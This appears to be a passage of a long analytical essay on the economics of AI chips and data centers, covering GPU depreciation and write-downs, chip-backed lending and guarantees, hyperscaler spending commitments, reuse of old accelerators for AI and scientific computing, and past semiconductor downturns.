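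Burry's figure now looks low on his own assumption. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure. If the same share of the $720–740 billion that four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026 goes on such equipment, shortening its assumed life from six years to three would add about $180 billion to depreciation by the end of 2028, not counting purchases in other years.

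The assumption that chips generally have a useful life of two or three years is much harder to defend. Few of Delta's chips needed replacing, and six-year-old A100s still rent for more than twice what they cost to run. Nvidia replied that its customers choose useful lives of four to six years based on how long their chips have stayed in use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* cites the ages at which Microsoft's cloud retired its older GPU models.

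The accusation of fraud has even less support. US rules treat a new accounting life as a change of estimate, which management must be able to justify to auditors, and Amazon and Meta both published the effect on their profits. But Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, also fairly objects to the replies that old chips still working doesn't prove the accounting is right, because a company can choose a sensible life and still record too little depreciation in the early years. It also doesn't prove that the investment earns enough to justify its cost.

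### One H100 over six years

Zeoli tests the timing of the charges on an H100 that cost $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, in the second half of 2023. The chip is in use 70% of the time and costs 40 cents an hour to run. It rents at the prevailing spot price for the first three years, and he assumes $2.35 an hour for the next three.

Straight-line depreciation charges one-sixth of the cost each year. A common front-loaded method, sum of the years' digits, adds the numbers from one to six to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on, down to 1/21 in the sixth. The last column of the table shows what the owner would charge if depreciation were the same share of the cash every year.

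| Year | Cash after running costs | Straight-line | Sum of the years' digits | In proportion to cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $11,400 | $12,900 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $9,500 | $7,000 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $7,600 | $5,800 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,700 | $4,800 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $3,800 | $4,800 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $1,900 | $4,800 |

Zeoli concludes that the front-loaded charge tracks the cash to within a few points throughout, but his figures contradict this. The charge equals 35% of the same year's cash in the first year, 54% in the second and 16% in the sixth. Straight-line depreciation is far too low in the first year, but it tracks the cash more closely than the front-loaded charge in the second, third and sixth.

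The case for front-loading also depends on the very high spot prices of 2023. If the owner had rented out the same chip on successive one-year contracts, at the prices SemiAnalysis found, the chip would have earned roughly $16,000, $10,000 and $9,000 in its first three years. It would have taken about three and a half years to pay for itself, instead of 17 months, and an even depreciation charge would have suited it reasonably well.

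For owners who did earn most of a chip's income early in its life, straight-line depreciation makes profit margins depend on growth. A fast-growing company has many new chips, which earn a lot relative to their depreciation charge. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of the cash the fleet earns if the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% if it doesn't grow. Profit margins would shrink by about nine percentage points if growth stopped, even if every chip kept working and rents followed the same path.

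Other industries adjust depreciation to market prices more often. Zeoli notes that car rental companies reset their depreciation every quarter based on used-car prices, and that Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when electric cars lost value.

### Four values for the same chip

Rajgopal finds that people in this debate often use different measures of value without saying so. His four measures give quite different answers for Zeoli's H100 after three years:

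| Measure | Meaning | Rough value |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | Price paid, minus depreciation so far | $20,000 |
| Value in use | Present value of what the chip will earn for its owner | $30,000 |
| Exit value | What a buyer would pay | $19,000–22,500 |
| Replacement value | Cost today of hardware that does the same work | $8,000–21,000 |

The value in use assumes $12,000 a year for three more years and a discount rate of 10%. The exit value comes from the prices of used eight-chip servers in early 2026. The replacement value starts from Carpinelli and colleagues' $3 million rack, or about $42,000 per GPU, and depends on whether each new GPU replaces two H100s or five. Rajgopal warns that "the same capability" is hard to define, since chips also differ in memory and energy use, and a new rack may need a new building.

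Exit value is the relevant measure for an owner who wants to leave the business. In this example it is well below value in use, so an owner with enough work for the chip would keep it. Exit value is also hard to observe because the market is so thin. Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* adds that some servers have resale restrictions, and that valuers mostly start from replacement cost and subtract depreciation.

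A chip's replacement value can fall while the chip earns as much as before, if better chips exist but are in short supply. The fall is still a warning of lower earnings in later years, because rents are likely to drop once the new chips become easy to get.

### When a write-down is due

Rajgopal explains that under US rules, a company adds up the cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment, without discounting later years. If the total is less than the book value, the company must write the equipment down to fair value, which is roughly the exit value.

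The three-year-old H100, with a book value of $20,000 and no resale value at the end, must be written down if rent falls below about $1.49 an hour. At $1.60, the chip would bring in $22,000 over three years, so no write-down is due, even though that income is worth only about $18,000 today at a 10% discount rate. At $1.40, it would bring in $18,400, less than its book value, so it fails the test. If buyers also discounted at 10%, its fair value would be about $15,000 and the owner would suddenly report a $5,000 loss. International rules compare the book value with discounted cash flows, so they could require a smaller write-down earlier.

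Companies usually apply the impairment test to groups of assets. A neocloud has to recover its chips' book value from rental income, while Meta's chips may belong to a group that also earns advertising revenue. A slump would therefore probably lead to write-downs at neoclouds first, and a lack of write-downs at Meta would be weak evidence of what its chips could sell for.

A write-down lowers profits and shrinks the balance sheet without using up cash or switching off any hardware. This can make it harder to borrow, which matters to companies that rely on loans to buy chips.

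### What lenders will accept

Nvidia wants long-term investors to treat its chips as they treat power stations or toll roads. In August 2026 it announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for its customers. Nvidia says this would be other people's capital, which the firms would raise over time and lend project by project. According to INDmoney, the plan so far rests on preliminary memorandums, so no one is yet obliged to provide the money. Fortune (2026) names insurers and pension funds as likely sources, because they owe annuities and pensions decades from now and look for assets that pay out over a similar period.

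The plan works best if chips last a long time. Nvidia points to multi-year A100 contracts that extend the chip's economic life "toward a decade". It also cites an estimate of 9 to 10 years for the GB300 NVL72 from Barkr, a firm that values AI collateral. Some banks and credit investors assume only three to four years, according to a Reuters report carried by Mint. The A100 contracts are evidence of a long life for one model, but the GB300 is so new that its figure can only be a forecast. An S&P Global Ratings director told Reuters that chips have so far worked well beyond five years, but that the agency still takes a conservative view of their value.

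A cautious lender may prefer a four-year loan even if it expects the chips to last longer, because the borrower will owe less if it defaults. Suppose a bank lends $32,000 against a $40,000 chip, and the borrower repays principal in equal annual amounts but defaults after three years. It still owes $8,000 on a four-year loan, or $22,400 on a ten-year loan. If the chip then sells for $10,000, about half the price of early 2026, the four-year lender gets all its money back and the ten-year lender loses $12,400. Zeoli reports that existing chip-backed loans run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does.

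Lenders also look for payment commitments from parties other than the borrower. CoreWeave raised $8.5 billion based on payments that Meta has promised, and Broadcom guaranteed over 80% of the $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips. In *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects project lenders to rely on take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. The firm adds that lenders will need clear rights over the revenue account and the main contracts as well as the hardware.

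*The Continuity Stack* (Perera, 2026) makes a similar point about CoreWeave's loan. Its security includes the customer's payments, the power supply, access to the site and the right to operate the machines. The lenders are preparing to keep the cluster running if CoreWeave fails, since a working cluster with a paying customer is worth far more than the chips alone. Loans like this make it less likely that a bankruptcy would reduce the computing power in use.

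### What Nvidia would guarantee

Nvidia has said it may in some cases guarantee the residual value of the chips, for up to 25% of a project. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) notes that such a guarantee could lower borrowers' interest rates. According to Mint, bankers and asset managers now expect some deals to need either more than 25% or a customer contract alongside the guarantee.

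The 25% could mean at least two things. Nvidia's wording suggests it might cover losses of up to a quarter of the project's value. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a promise that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value. The firm also expects the debt to be layered, with junior investors taking losses before senior ones in return for higher interest.

An owner might buy $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money, $20 million of junior debt and $60 million of senior debt. If the owner fails early and the chips sell for $30 million, the owner loses its entire stake and the lenders are $50 million short.

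| Who pays | Nvidia covers losses up to $25 million | Nvidia promises a value of at least $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $25 million | nothing |
| Junior lenders | $20 million | $20 million |
| Senior lenders | $5 million | $30 million |

Under the second reading, the chips have kept 30% of their value, so Nvidia owes nothing. Insurers and pension funds are the most likely holders of senior debt, so they would want to know which reading applies.

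Nvidia has taken on a much larger single exposure in Ohio. INDmoney reports that it has guaranteed up to $105 billion on leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing at a campus OpenAI is expected to occupy. According to Perera, Nvidia's support extends to land, power and the building shell, and OpenAI's lease should run for 20 years. A guarantee on the site helps keep it available for several generations of chips. Like Broadcom, though, Nvidia would most likely have to pay on its guarantee when its own sales were falling.

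### What buyers have already promised to spend

The next table lists commitments from Microsoft's annual report for June 2026 and from Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), which describes Meta's position at the end of March.

| Buyer | Commitment | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Leases not yet begun, mainly data centers | $329.1 billion | Begin by fiscal 2033 and last 1–20 years; some are conditional |
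| Microsoft | Construction, mainly data centers | $34.6 billion | |
| Meta | Leases not yet begun | $182.9 billion | Begin by 2036 and last up to 30 years |
| Meta | Cloud capacity, servers, data centers and other purchases | $237.7 billion | Non-cancelable; $89.9 billion due by the end of 2027 |
| Meta | Further cloud capacity | up to $14.7 billion | Five years; shrinks if the provider finds other customers |
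| Meta | Renewable energy | | 3–25 years, with no fixed or minimum volume |

These totals have grown quickly. A year earlier, Microsoft had only $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Meta signed about $24 billion of further non-cancelable contracts in April alone, and *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) puts Meta's AI commitments at $454.5 billion by the third quarter.

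The payments are spread over many years. If Microsoft's new leases lasted 15 years on average, they would cost about $22 billion a year, which Microsoft can afford with net income of $134 billion. Its commercial contracts with customers, which include office software as well as cloud computing, are worth $678 billion but have an average duration of only about 2.3 years, so Microsoft would still owe the rent if customers didn't renew.

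Some contracts are much easier to leave than others. Some of Microsoft's existing leases allow it to terminate within a year, and it doesn't disclose how much of the $329.1 billion is conditional, as BTW Media points out. Meta's energy contracts set no minimum volume, but a contract of this kind may still commit the buyer to take whatever a wind or solar farm produces. Meta's $14.7 billion cloud contract is easy to leave in a boom, when the provider can sell the capacity to someone else, but in a slump nobody else would want the capacity and Meta would have to pay.

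Some buyers have set money aside for their suppliers in advance. Microsoft holds $11.3 billion of restricted investments under an agreement with a supplier, and Meta has set aside $5 billion until it meets its obligations under a purchase contract.

AI developers have in turn made long-term commitments to the cloud companies. Amazon says that OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts. Since five gigawatts is an upper limit, the minimum Anthropic must take may be much smaller.

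Commitments to buildings can also make it worthwhile to keep buying chips. Before a company signs anything, an NVL72 rack has to earn back the full $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling. Once the company has to pay for the building anyway, the rack has to earn back only its own $3 million. The rent a rack earns could fall about a third below the level that justified the whole project, and the company might still do better to fill the building than leave it empty.

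Reported capital spending is an unreliable guide to how much a company plans to build. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the accounting life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that, as a result, more future leases would fall outside capital spending. BTW Media reports that the change lowered the company's 2026 capital spending forecast by about $15 billion, from $190 billion to $175 billion, without changing what it planned to build.

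### Who would lose if spending stopped

If spending stopped because demand for AI had collapsed, hyperscalers' shareholders would bear most of the loss on chips bought with the companies' own cash, through write-downs and years of depreciation on idle machines. At a neocloud, shareholders would lose their money first, then junior lenders, then senior ones. Guarantors would cover part of the shortfall, and Broadcom could owe $28 billion or more on the Anthropic deal alone, depending on what the chips fetched.

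Customer contracts can move the loss to a different company. If Meta stopped needing CoreWeave's computing but kept paying for it, Meta's shareholders would bear the cost and the lenders behind the $8.5 billion loan would lose nothing. An AI developer without another profitable business might not be able to keep paying. Its cloud provider would then get the chips back, and a landlord or guarantor could be left with the building.

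Different companies would bear the losses if purchases stopped while demand held up, for example because governments banned new AI chips. Existing chips would probably rent for more, so their owners could repay their loans and guarantors of residual value would have little to pay. Chipmakers would lose their sales. Microsoft and Meta could owe rent for decades on data centers with no new chips to put in them, unless the ban gave them a legal way out of the leases.

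## What else AI chips and data centers can be used for

Owners can limit these losses by finding other work for the hardware. Most reuse happens within AI, such as moving chips from training to inference or from large models to small ones, so it doesn't reduce AI computing. Work outside AI, such as climate simulation, takes capacity away from AI while it lasts. But some of the newest AI chips do that work badly, and demand for it is small compared with the installed stock of AI hardware.

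### What decides where a chip can go

A model has to fit in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on one B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory, but not on one H100, which has 80, or on one of the V100s that sell for $60, which have only 16. The speed of the memory matters too, because a chip that generates text has to read the parameters repeatedly as it produces tokens. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, note that generative models depend more on this speed than earlier kinds of AI did.

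If a model doesn't fit on one chip, several chips must share it and pass results to each other. Training needs much faster links than inference, since the chips also have to combine their changes to the parameters after every step.

The main obstacle to using AI chips outside AI is often their number format, because many simulations need more precise numbers than AI programs do. A buyer also needs software that runs on the chip. Even a chip that meets both conditions may use too much electricity to be worth running.

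### A large language model on discarded V100s

The *DumpsterCluster* trial tested how far reuse within AI can go. Cao and colleagues put 128 V100s into 16 servers built entirely from second-hand parts and ran language models on them for a year. The whole system cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026.

Standard software usually splits each layer of a model across several GPUs, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. This works well on new chips with fast links. Cao and colleagues instead gave each V100 whole layers, so it only had to pass its finished output to the next GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model could occupy up to 80 GPUs in a row. Each link had to carry only about 3 gigabytes a second, although a V100's links can carry 300. The servers' CPUs handled the transfers, so the GPUs could keep computing.

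The table shows how many tokens per second each system processed with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column gives the electricity use for long prompts, including cooling, inferred from the trial's carbon figures.

| System | Long prompts, short answers | Short prompts, long answers | Typical chats | Electricity per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 V100s | 1,512 | 2,536 | 3,520 | 1.7 kWh |
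| 8 A100s | 8,642 | 5,366 | 3,402 | 0.10 kWh |
| 8 H100s | 19,885 | 10,372 | 5,265 | 0.06 kWh |
| 8 B200s | 37,045 | 24,695 | 41,857 | 0.04 kWh |

The V100 speeds are exactly eight times those of a 16-GPU group, so they were probably scaled up from a smaller test, which is reasonable because the groups can serve separate requests. The B200s also ran much newer software than the A100s and H100s, which probably explains part of their lead. All these speeds are totals across users, and passing each request through a long chain of GPUs could still make each user wait longer for an answer.

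Cao and colleagues report that the V100s process 3.2 times as many tokens per dollar of hardware as the B200s, judging by the long-prompt results. But this compares the price of bare V100s ($7,680) with that of a complete B200 system ($600,000). Including the V100s' servers and network shrinks the advantage to about 10% on long prompts, though the V100s still do more than twice as well per dollar on the other two tasks.

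The cost of electricity can cancel out the low purchase price of older chips. Cao and colleagues estimate that, at US power prices, processing long prompts over three years costs 26 cents per million tokens on the V100s and 18 cents on the B200s. Counting the full $22,000 raises the V100 figure to about 36 cents, still well below the 88 cents one company charged customers for a model of this size.

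The true cost is probably higher, because the trial's energy figures imply that each V100 drew only about 60 watts, with nothing left over for the servers' CPUs. A V100 can draw 300 watts. At that power, electricity alone would cost about $1 per million tokens in the US, more than the customer pays.

Old chips run small models better than large ones, but not for every task. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the 128 V100s processed long prompts 3.6 times as fast as a single B200, but they were slower than the B200 on typical chats and less than a third as fast when the answers were long.

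The cluster was fairly reliable. It had 58 incidents in the year, and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight required replacement parts, only one of which was a GPU. Cao and colleagues had removed weak chips beforehand, so an untested batch would probably be less reliable. They don't recommend such clusters for training, where slow links would delay every step and one failure can set back the whole job.

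Old chips can keep serving large models, but they need a lot of space and power. Matching eight B200s on long prompts would take more than 3,000 V100s in about 390 servers. An owner with cheap electricity and empty buildings might accept that, especially if new chips were unavailable.

### Lighter duty at a French supercomputer

Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, reuses its GPUs for lighter work after five or six years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* assumes that this second use lasts four years. The operators also recondition old storage equipment, which extends its life by about half.

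French electricity produces little carbon, so manufacturing accounts for 46% of the yearly emissions of Jean Zay's H100 section. That gives the operators a reason to keep equipment longer, but it doesn't mean old chips should do the same work as new ones. Even with wind power and no manufacturing emissions counted, the *DumpsterCluster* V100s caused about 28 times as much carbon per token as B200s on the long-prompt test. Using old machines only occasionally avoids much of this problem, because they use less electricity and may not be worth replacing.

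### Why simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic

Simulations of weather, engines or nuclear reactors usually calculate how a system changes over many small steps. Each step starts from the previous result, so rounding errors can build up. In a common 16-bit format, numbers near 1,000 are spaced half a unit apart. Adding 0.1 to 1,000 therefore gives 1,000 again, and doing this a thousand times still gives 1,000 instead of 1,100. A 64-bit number keeps about 16 significant digits, which makes such errors tiny.

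Language models can work with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, so Nvidia has devoted more and more of its chips to low-precision arithmetic. The next table shows the peak speed of each chip's own 64-bit hardware in teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second. The A100 and H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheets (NVIDIA 2020, 2023), and the others come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues 2026).

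| Chip | 64-bit speed |
|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 teraflops |
| H100 | 67 teraflops |
| B200 | 40 teraflops |
| B300 | 1.3 teraflops |
| Rubin | 33 teraflops |

A rack of 72 B300s has less 64-bit computing capacity than two H100s. The older H100 could therefore be far more useful to a laboratory that runs simulations, although the B300 is much better at AI.

Peak arithmetic speed matters less for programs that spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. But a chip can be so slow at 64-bit arithmetic that the arithmetic, rather than memory, limits their speed. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a program that updates each point on a grid from its neighbors. A B300's memory could supply enough data to run it at 4 teraflops, but the chip's 64-bit hardware can reach only 1.3 teraflops.

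Świrydowicz and colleagues tested 131 pieces of scientific code on a recent AMD chip and found that memory speed limited most of them. They estimate that arithmetic speed would become the limit for about 50 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X, an AI chip from AMD. The researchers work for AMD, which is preparing to sell a different chip with strong 64-bit hardware, so they have an interest in this conclusion, although their criticism also applies to AMD's own MI455X.

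### Getting 64-bit results from low-precision hardware

Software can build a precise multiplication out of several rough ones. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, for example, a program can split the numbers into 12, 34, 56 and 78, multiply the pieces and add the results with the right number of zeros:

*12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652.*

The Ozaki scheme applies this idea to matrices, the grids of numbers that AI chips multiply quickly. Its original version splits each 64-bit number into seven or eight pieces and needs up to 64 small multiplications. A newer version uses remainders from division and needs about 16.

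*Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, by Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), describes software that makes emulating 64-bit arithmetic safer. The software checks how widely the numbers vary and chooses how many pieces to split them into. If emulation would be inaccurate or slow, it switches to the chip's 64-bit hardware. On a GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a CPU, the software multiplied matrices up to 2.3 times as fast as the 64-bit hardware. The safeguard would help less on a B300, where the 64-bit hardware is very slow.

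In tests by Świrydowicz and colleagues, a GB300 multiplied very large matrices at 74 teraflops with emulation, compared with 1.1 without it. For small matrices, emulation was slower. It also needs far more memory. One multiplication used 37.5 gigabytes without emulation and 100 to 120 with it. When the numbers in a matrix differed enormously in size, the emulated answers could be badly wrong, while the 64-bit hardware's answers were correct.

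Whether this makes AI chips suitable for science depends mainly on how much scientific work consists of multiplying large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 10% does, because such multiplication dominated only one of the 11 applications and benchmarks they examined. Their estimate is based on the number of programs, so the share of computing time could be different.

Matsuoka, who directs a Japanese supercomputing center, argues that many other calculations can be rewritten as matrix multiplications. The extra arithmetic may add little time if the chip would otherwise be waiting for data from memory. He estimates that emulation could raise a B300's 64-bit speed to about 135 teraflops, nearly twice what Świrydowicz and colleagues measured. But he says some important calculations remain difficult, including the three-dimensional Fourier transforms used to analyze waves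 and fluids. He expects these to take five to seven times as long on a B300 as they would if memory speed were the only limit. His argument relies on a model of the hardware, not yet on measurements.

Better software should close part of the gap. In *EmuGEMM*, Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026) multiplied one type of matrix up to 5.5 times as fast as standard 64-bit software on Blackwell, partly by keeping intermediate results on the chip. Software also has to adapt as chips change. The B300 has far fewer 8-bit integer units than its predecessor, but *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows how 4-bit units can do the same job exactly.

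A laboratory buying used chips in a slump would mostly want to run its existing programs, so AMD's results are a better guide than Matsuoka's argument to what it would pay. Matsuoka may still be right about programs that scientists are willing to rewrite.

### Graphics, data analysis and recommendations

The graphics processors that train AI models are not designed for graphics. An H100, for example, has no special hardware for ray tracing, the method of simulating light that films and games use. Nvidia sells other chips for graphics in data centers, such as the L4 and L40S. Their owners could switch more easily between rendering and small AI models, but the industry is spending most of its money on other chips.

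Some kinds of data analysis suit AI chips well. The H100 has instructions that speed up the comparison of DNA sequences, a task that doesn't need 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA advertises a 40-fold gain over CPUs, but that compares four H100s with a two-CPU server, so the gain per chip is about 20-fold. Databases and business programs can also run on GPUs if someone has adapted the software, but many have no reason to move because they already run adequately on cheaper processors.

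Recommendation systems choose which posts, products or advertisements people see. They are a form of AI, but companies would still need them if demand for chatbots collapsed. They often store large tables about users and items, so they benefit from chips with more memory. NVIDIA (2021) reports that an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory trained one such model up to three times as fast as the 40-gigabyte version.

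Meta can use old chips in its huge advertising business, an option that a neocloud lacks. But Meta already has hardware for that business, and I have seen no public figures on how many more chips it could profitably use.

### GPUs and in-house chips

Nvidia's GPUs have the widest range of possible second uses. By the company's count, an H100 can speed up more than 3,000 applications.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are more specialized. Reuther and colleagues classify both as tensor processors, built around the matrix arithmetic that AI needs. The first two generations of Meta's in-house chips are even more specialized because they focus on inference, which makes them poor candidates for reuse in training. In-house chips can be less specialized than this. For example, the Japanese company Preferred Networks designed one that also handles 64-bit numbers.

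This specialization matters much less within AI, as Google's long use of its TPUs shows. Google can move an old TPU from one of its own services to another, or rent it to a customer while keeping control of the software and the building. A company can therefore reuse its in-house chips easily as long as it has AI work for them, but would find them hard to sell otherwise.

### Buildings, cooling and power

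The parts of a data center that outlast its chips are also easier to repurpose than the chips. The building that houses the Jean Zay supercomputer is more than 50 years old. When the operators added H100s in 2024, they kept the power and cooling systems they had been using in 2020.

An AI data center could house ordinary cloud servers. Carpinelli and colleagues judge that these still bring in most of the large cloud companies' cloud revenue. But an AI data center would be an expensive place to put them, because it is built for racks that need much more power and more advanced cooling. The GPUs in an NVL72 rack can draw about 72 kilowatts, enough for seven ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each. A hall designed for AI might run out of floor space long before ordinary servers used all its power, and its liquid cooling would be of little use to servers cooled by air.

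A data center's grid connection may be its most valuable part, because new connections can take a long time to get. A factory or another data center could use it if the location suited them and the power company allowed the transfer. Bitcoin miners, for example, have already sold sites with power to AI companies. But if many AI companies gave up their sites at once, connections would be less scarce and would sell for less.

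Land, buildings, power and cooling make up only about a third of the cost of an NVL72 rack, so an owner who recovered all of that and nothing from the chips would still lose two-thirds of the investment. The owner would probably recover less, because part of that third pays for equipment that only an AI data center needs.

Even a data center's waste heat can be useful. Jean Zay sends a local heating network enough to warm about 1,500 new homes, though this use would end if the computers were shut down.

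These long-lived parts also make a halt easier to reverse. If a government removed the chips but left the buildings and grid connections in place, companies could resume computing as soon as they had new chips.

### How many chips could users outside AI absorb?

Scientific computing is the easiest of these markets to measure, because the TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest known supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives a combined speed of 18.73 exaflops for all 500 in June 2026. An exaflop is a million teraflops. The top machine, China's LineShine, reached about 80% of its theoretical peak in the test, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). At the same efficiency, the number of H100s needed to replace the whole list would be

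*18,730,000 ÷ (0.8 × 67) ≈ 350,000.*

That is little more than 2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's early estimate of the installed stock, which has grown since.

The share would be larger with newer chips, because they have less 64-bit capacity for the same AI capacity. Replacing the list would take about 585,000 B200s, or roughly 9% of the stock by AI performance. With B300s it would take 18 million, which together would have more AI capacity than the entire estimated stock. Since 350,000 H100s could do the same work, no laboratory would pay to house and power that many B300s.

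Laboratories also would not replace all their machines at once, so yearly demand is a better guide, and it is much smaller. The Next Platform (2025) counted 1.48 exaflops of new capacity on the November 2025 TOP500 list. The total rose by another 3.74 exaflops by June 2026, but 2.2 of that came from LineShine, which uses only CPUs. Without LineShine, growth over those two lists equaled about 50,000 H100s, while Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data center GPUs in 2023 alone. Growth may also be slowing, since TOP500 (2026) reports only 27 new systems on the November 2026 list, the fewest ever.

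If laboratories also replaced a sixth of the listed capacity each year, total demand would be around 110,000 H100s. The list leaves out many company clusters, smaller university machines and secret government systems, so the true figure might be three times as high. If very low prices then doubled it, science would absorb about 660,000 H100s a year, or 4% of the stock. Both multipliers are guesses meant to be generous. The list also includes machines that spend much of their time on AI, which raises the estimate further.

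Graphics, genetics and business data could add to this demand, but there is no similar count of how much computing they need. Their demand would have to be many times that of scientific computing to absorb most of the stock of AI chips. Cheap chips might encourage new uses, but even if the chips were free, users would have to pay for electricity, staff and software.

Chips sold to laboratories may also still be used for AI. NVIDIA (2026) markets its Rubin systems to laboratories for both simulation and AI, and several laboratories in Germany and the US have chosen them. The H100s in the Jean Zay supercomputer serve French scientists, but they were also used to train Lucie, a 7-billion-parameter language model, in about three months with only about 5% of their yearly capacity.

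## How past semiconductor downturns unfolded

If users outside AI could absorb only a small share of the installed chips, a fall in AI demand would mostly reduce production of new ones. Chipmakers have been through several such slumps. Each time, customers cut orders and chipmakers cut investment within a few quarters, but factories adjusted much more slowly, and many kept producing at a loss.

### Why chip-making is cyclical

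A chip factory, or fab, costs $4–20 billion and takes about two years to build. It then needs two or three more years to reach its best share of working chips, according to Namdar and Saénz (2024), in *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. SemiWiki estimates that adding capacity to an existing fab takes two or three quarters. In a talk during the 2001 slump, summarized in the National Academies' *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries*, the economist Kenneth Flamm explained that companies order fabs when demand jumps, but demand may be fading by the time the fabs are ready. A company that then wants to leave the business, he added, will get little for its fab.

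Once a fab is built, it usually makes sense to run it, for the same reason it makes sense to keep running an old accelerator. If a memory chip costs $5 to make, $3 for the factory and $2 for materials, power and labor, the company should keep producing until the price falls below $2.

Chipmakers have further reasons to keep output high. Flamm estimates that doubling output cuts the cost of each chip by about 30%, compared with 10–15% for military aircraft. Upgrading to a newer manufacturing process also lowers costs by fitting more chips onto each silicon wafer, so a company that upgrades to survive a glut adds to the oversupply. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) cites an upgrade that raised output of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, by about 30%.

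Demand for chips also swings more than demand for the products that contain them. Manufacturers hoard chips in a shortage and use up their stocks afterwards, so a small change in sales of phones or cars can cause a much larger change in chip orders. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®–Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* concludes that the trigger for a downturn always comes from the demand side. Moure (2023), in *Technological Change and Strategic Sabotage*, puts more emphasis on how the largest chipmakers' conduct is linked to shortages and profits. Both could be right, since IDC (2026) attributes the current memory shortage mainly to AI demand but partly to producers deliberately limiting supply.

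### The 2001 slump

World chip sales fell 32%, from $204.4 billion in 2000 to $138.9 billion in 2001, as the internet and telecoms boom ended. Several months into 2001, the industry's statistics group was still forecasting a fall of only 13.5%, according to Computerworld. In September, sales were 44.6% lower than a year earlier. The head of the US trade association said unit sales of many products had grown that quarter, so lower prices were probably the main problem by then (Vision Systems Design, *Sales in worldwide semiconductor markets expected to grow in fourth quarter*).

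Investment fell even faster than sales. Chipmakers bought $28.1 billion of equipment in 2001, 41% less than the year before, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). New orders in the fourth quarter were 67% lower than a year earlier, as Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall* reports, and equipment sales in Taiwan fell 65% over the year.

Existing factories kept running, though many used less of their capacity. Flamm said that fabs near the technological frontier typically used 90–97% of their capacity in the boom years but only 70–80% in 2001. The newest ones still ran almost full because they could make the most advanced chips economically. Toshiba decided to stop making standard DRAM and agreed to sell its American plant to Micron, a US memory maker, according to Design & Reuse's *2002 will bring more chip consolidation after worst year ever, says Dataquest*.

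Chip sales recovered slowly. They rose in every quarter of 2002, but the total for the year was only 1.3% higher than in 2001, according to Vision Systems Design's *Global chip sales up 1.3% in recovery year* (2003). Fourth-quarter sales were still about 25% below the quarterly average for 2000.

### The memory slump of 2018–2019

World chip sales fell 12% in 2019, to $412 billion. Gartner (2020), whose totals differ slightly, attributes the decline to an oversupply of DRAM. Its figures imply that memory accounted for about 90% of the decline and that sales of all other chips fell by less than 2%.

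Memory revenue fell 32.6% in 2019, although the number of memory chips sold rose slightly, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Worldwide Semiconductor Sales Decrease 12 Percent to $412 Billion in 2019*. The average price must therefore have fallen by about a third. DRAM revenue fell 37.1%, and revenue from NAND flash, which stores files on phones and solid-state drives, fell 25.9%.

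Chipmakers reduced production somewhat in 2019. Silicon wafer shipments, measured by area, fell 7%, which SEMI's *2019 Global Silicon Shipments Dip From 2018 Record High* (2020) attributes to the memory market. But customers still received at least as many memory chips as in 2018, a boom year, and paid much less for them.

World chip sales had only partly recovered by January 2020, when they were still about 9% below their 2018 monthly average. They were just 0.3% below their level a year earlier, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Down Slightly Year-to-Year in January* (2020), but the slump had already begun by January 2019.

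Lee predicted in 2015 that the memory cycle would fade because only three large DRAM makers remained, and they could limit their expansion more easily than many competitors could. The 2019 slump is strong evidence against the prediction, and a worse slump followed three years later.

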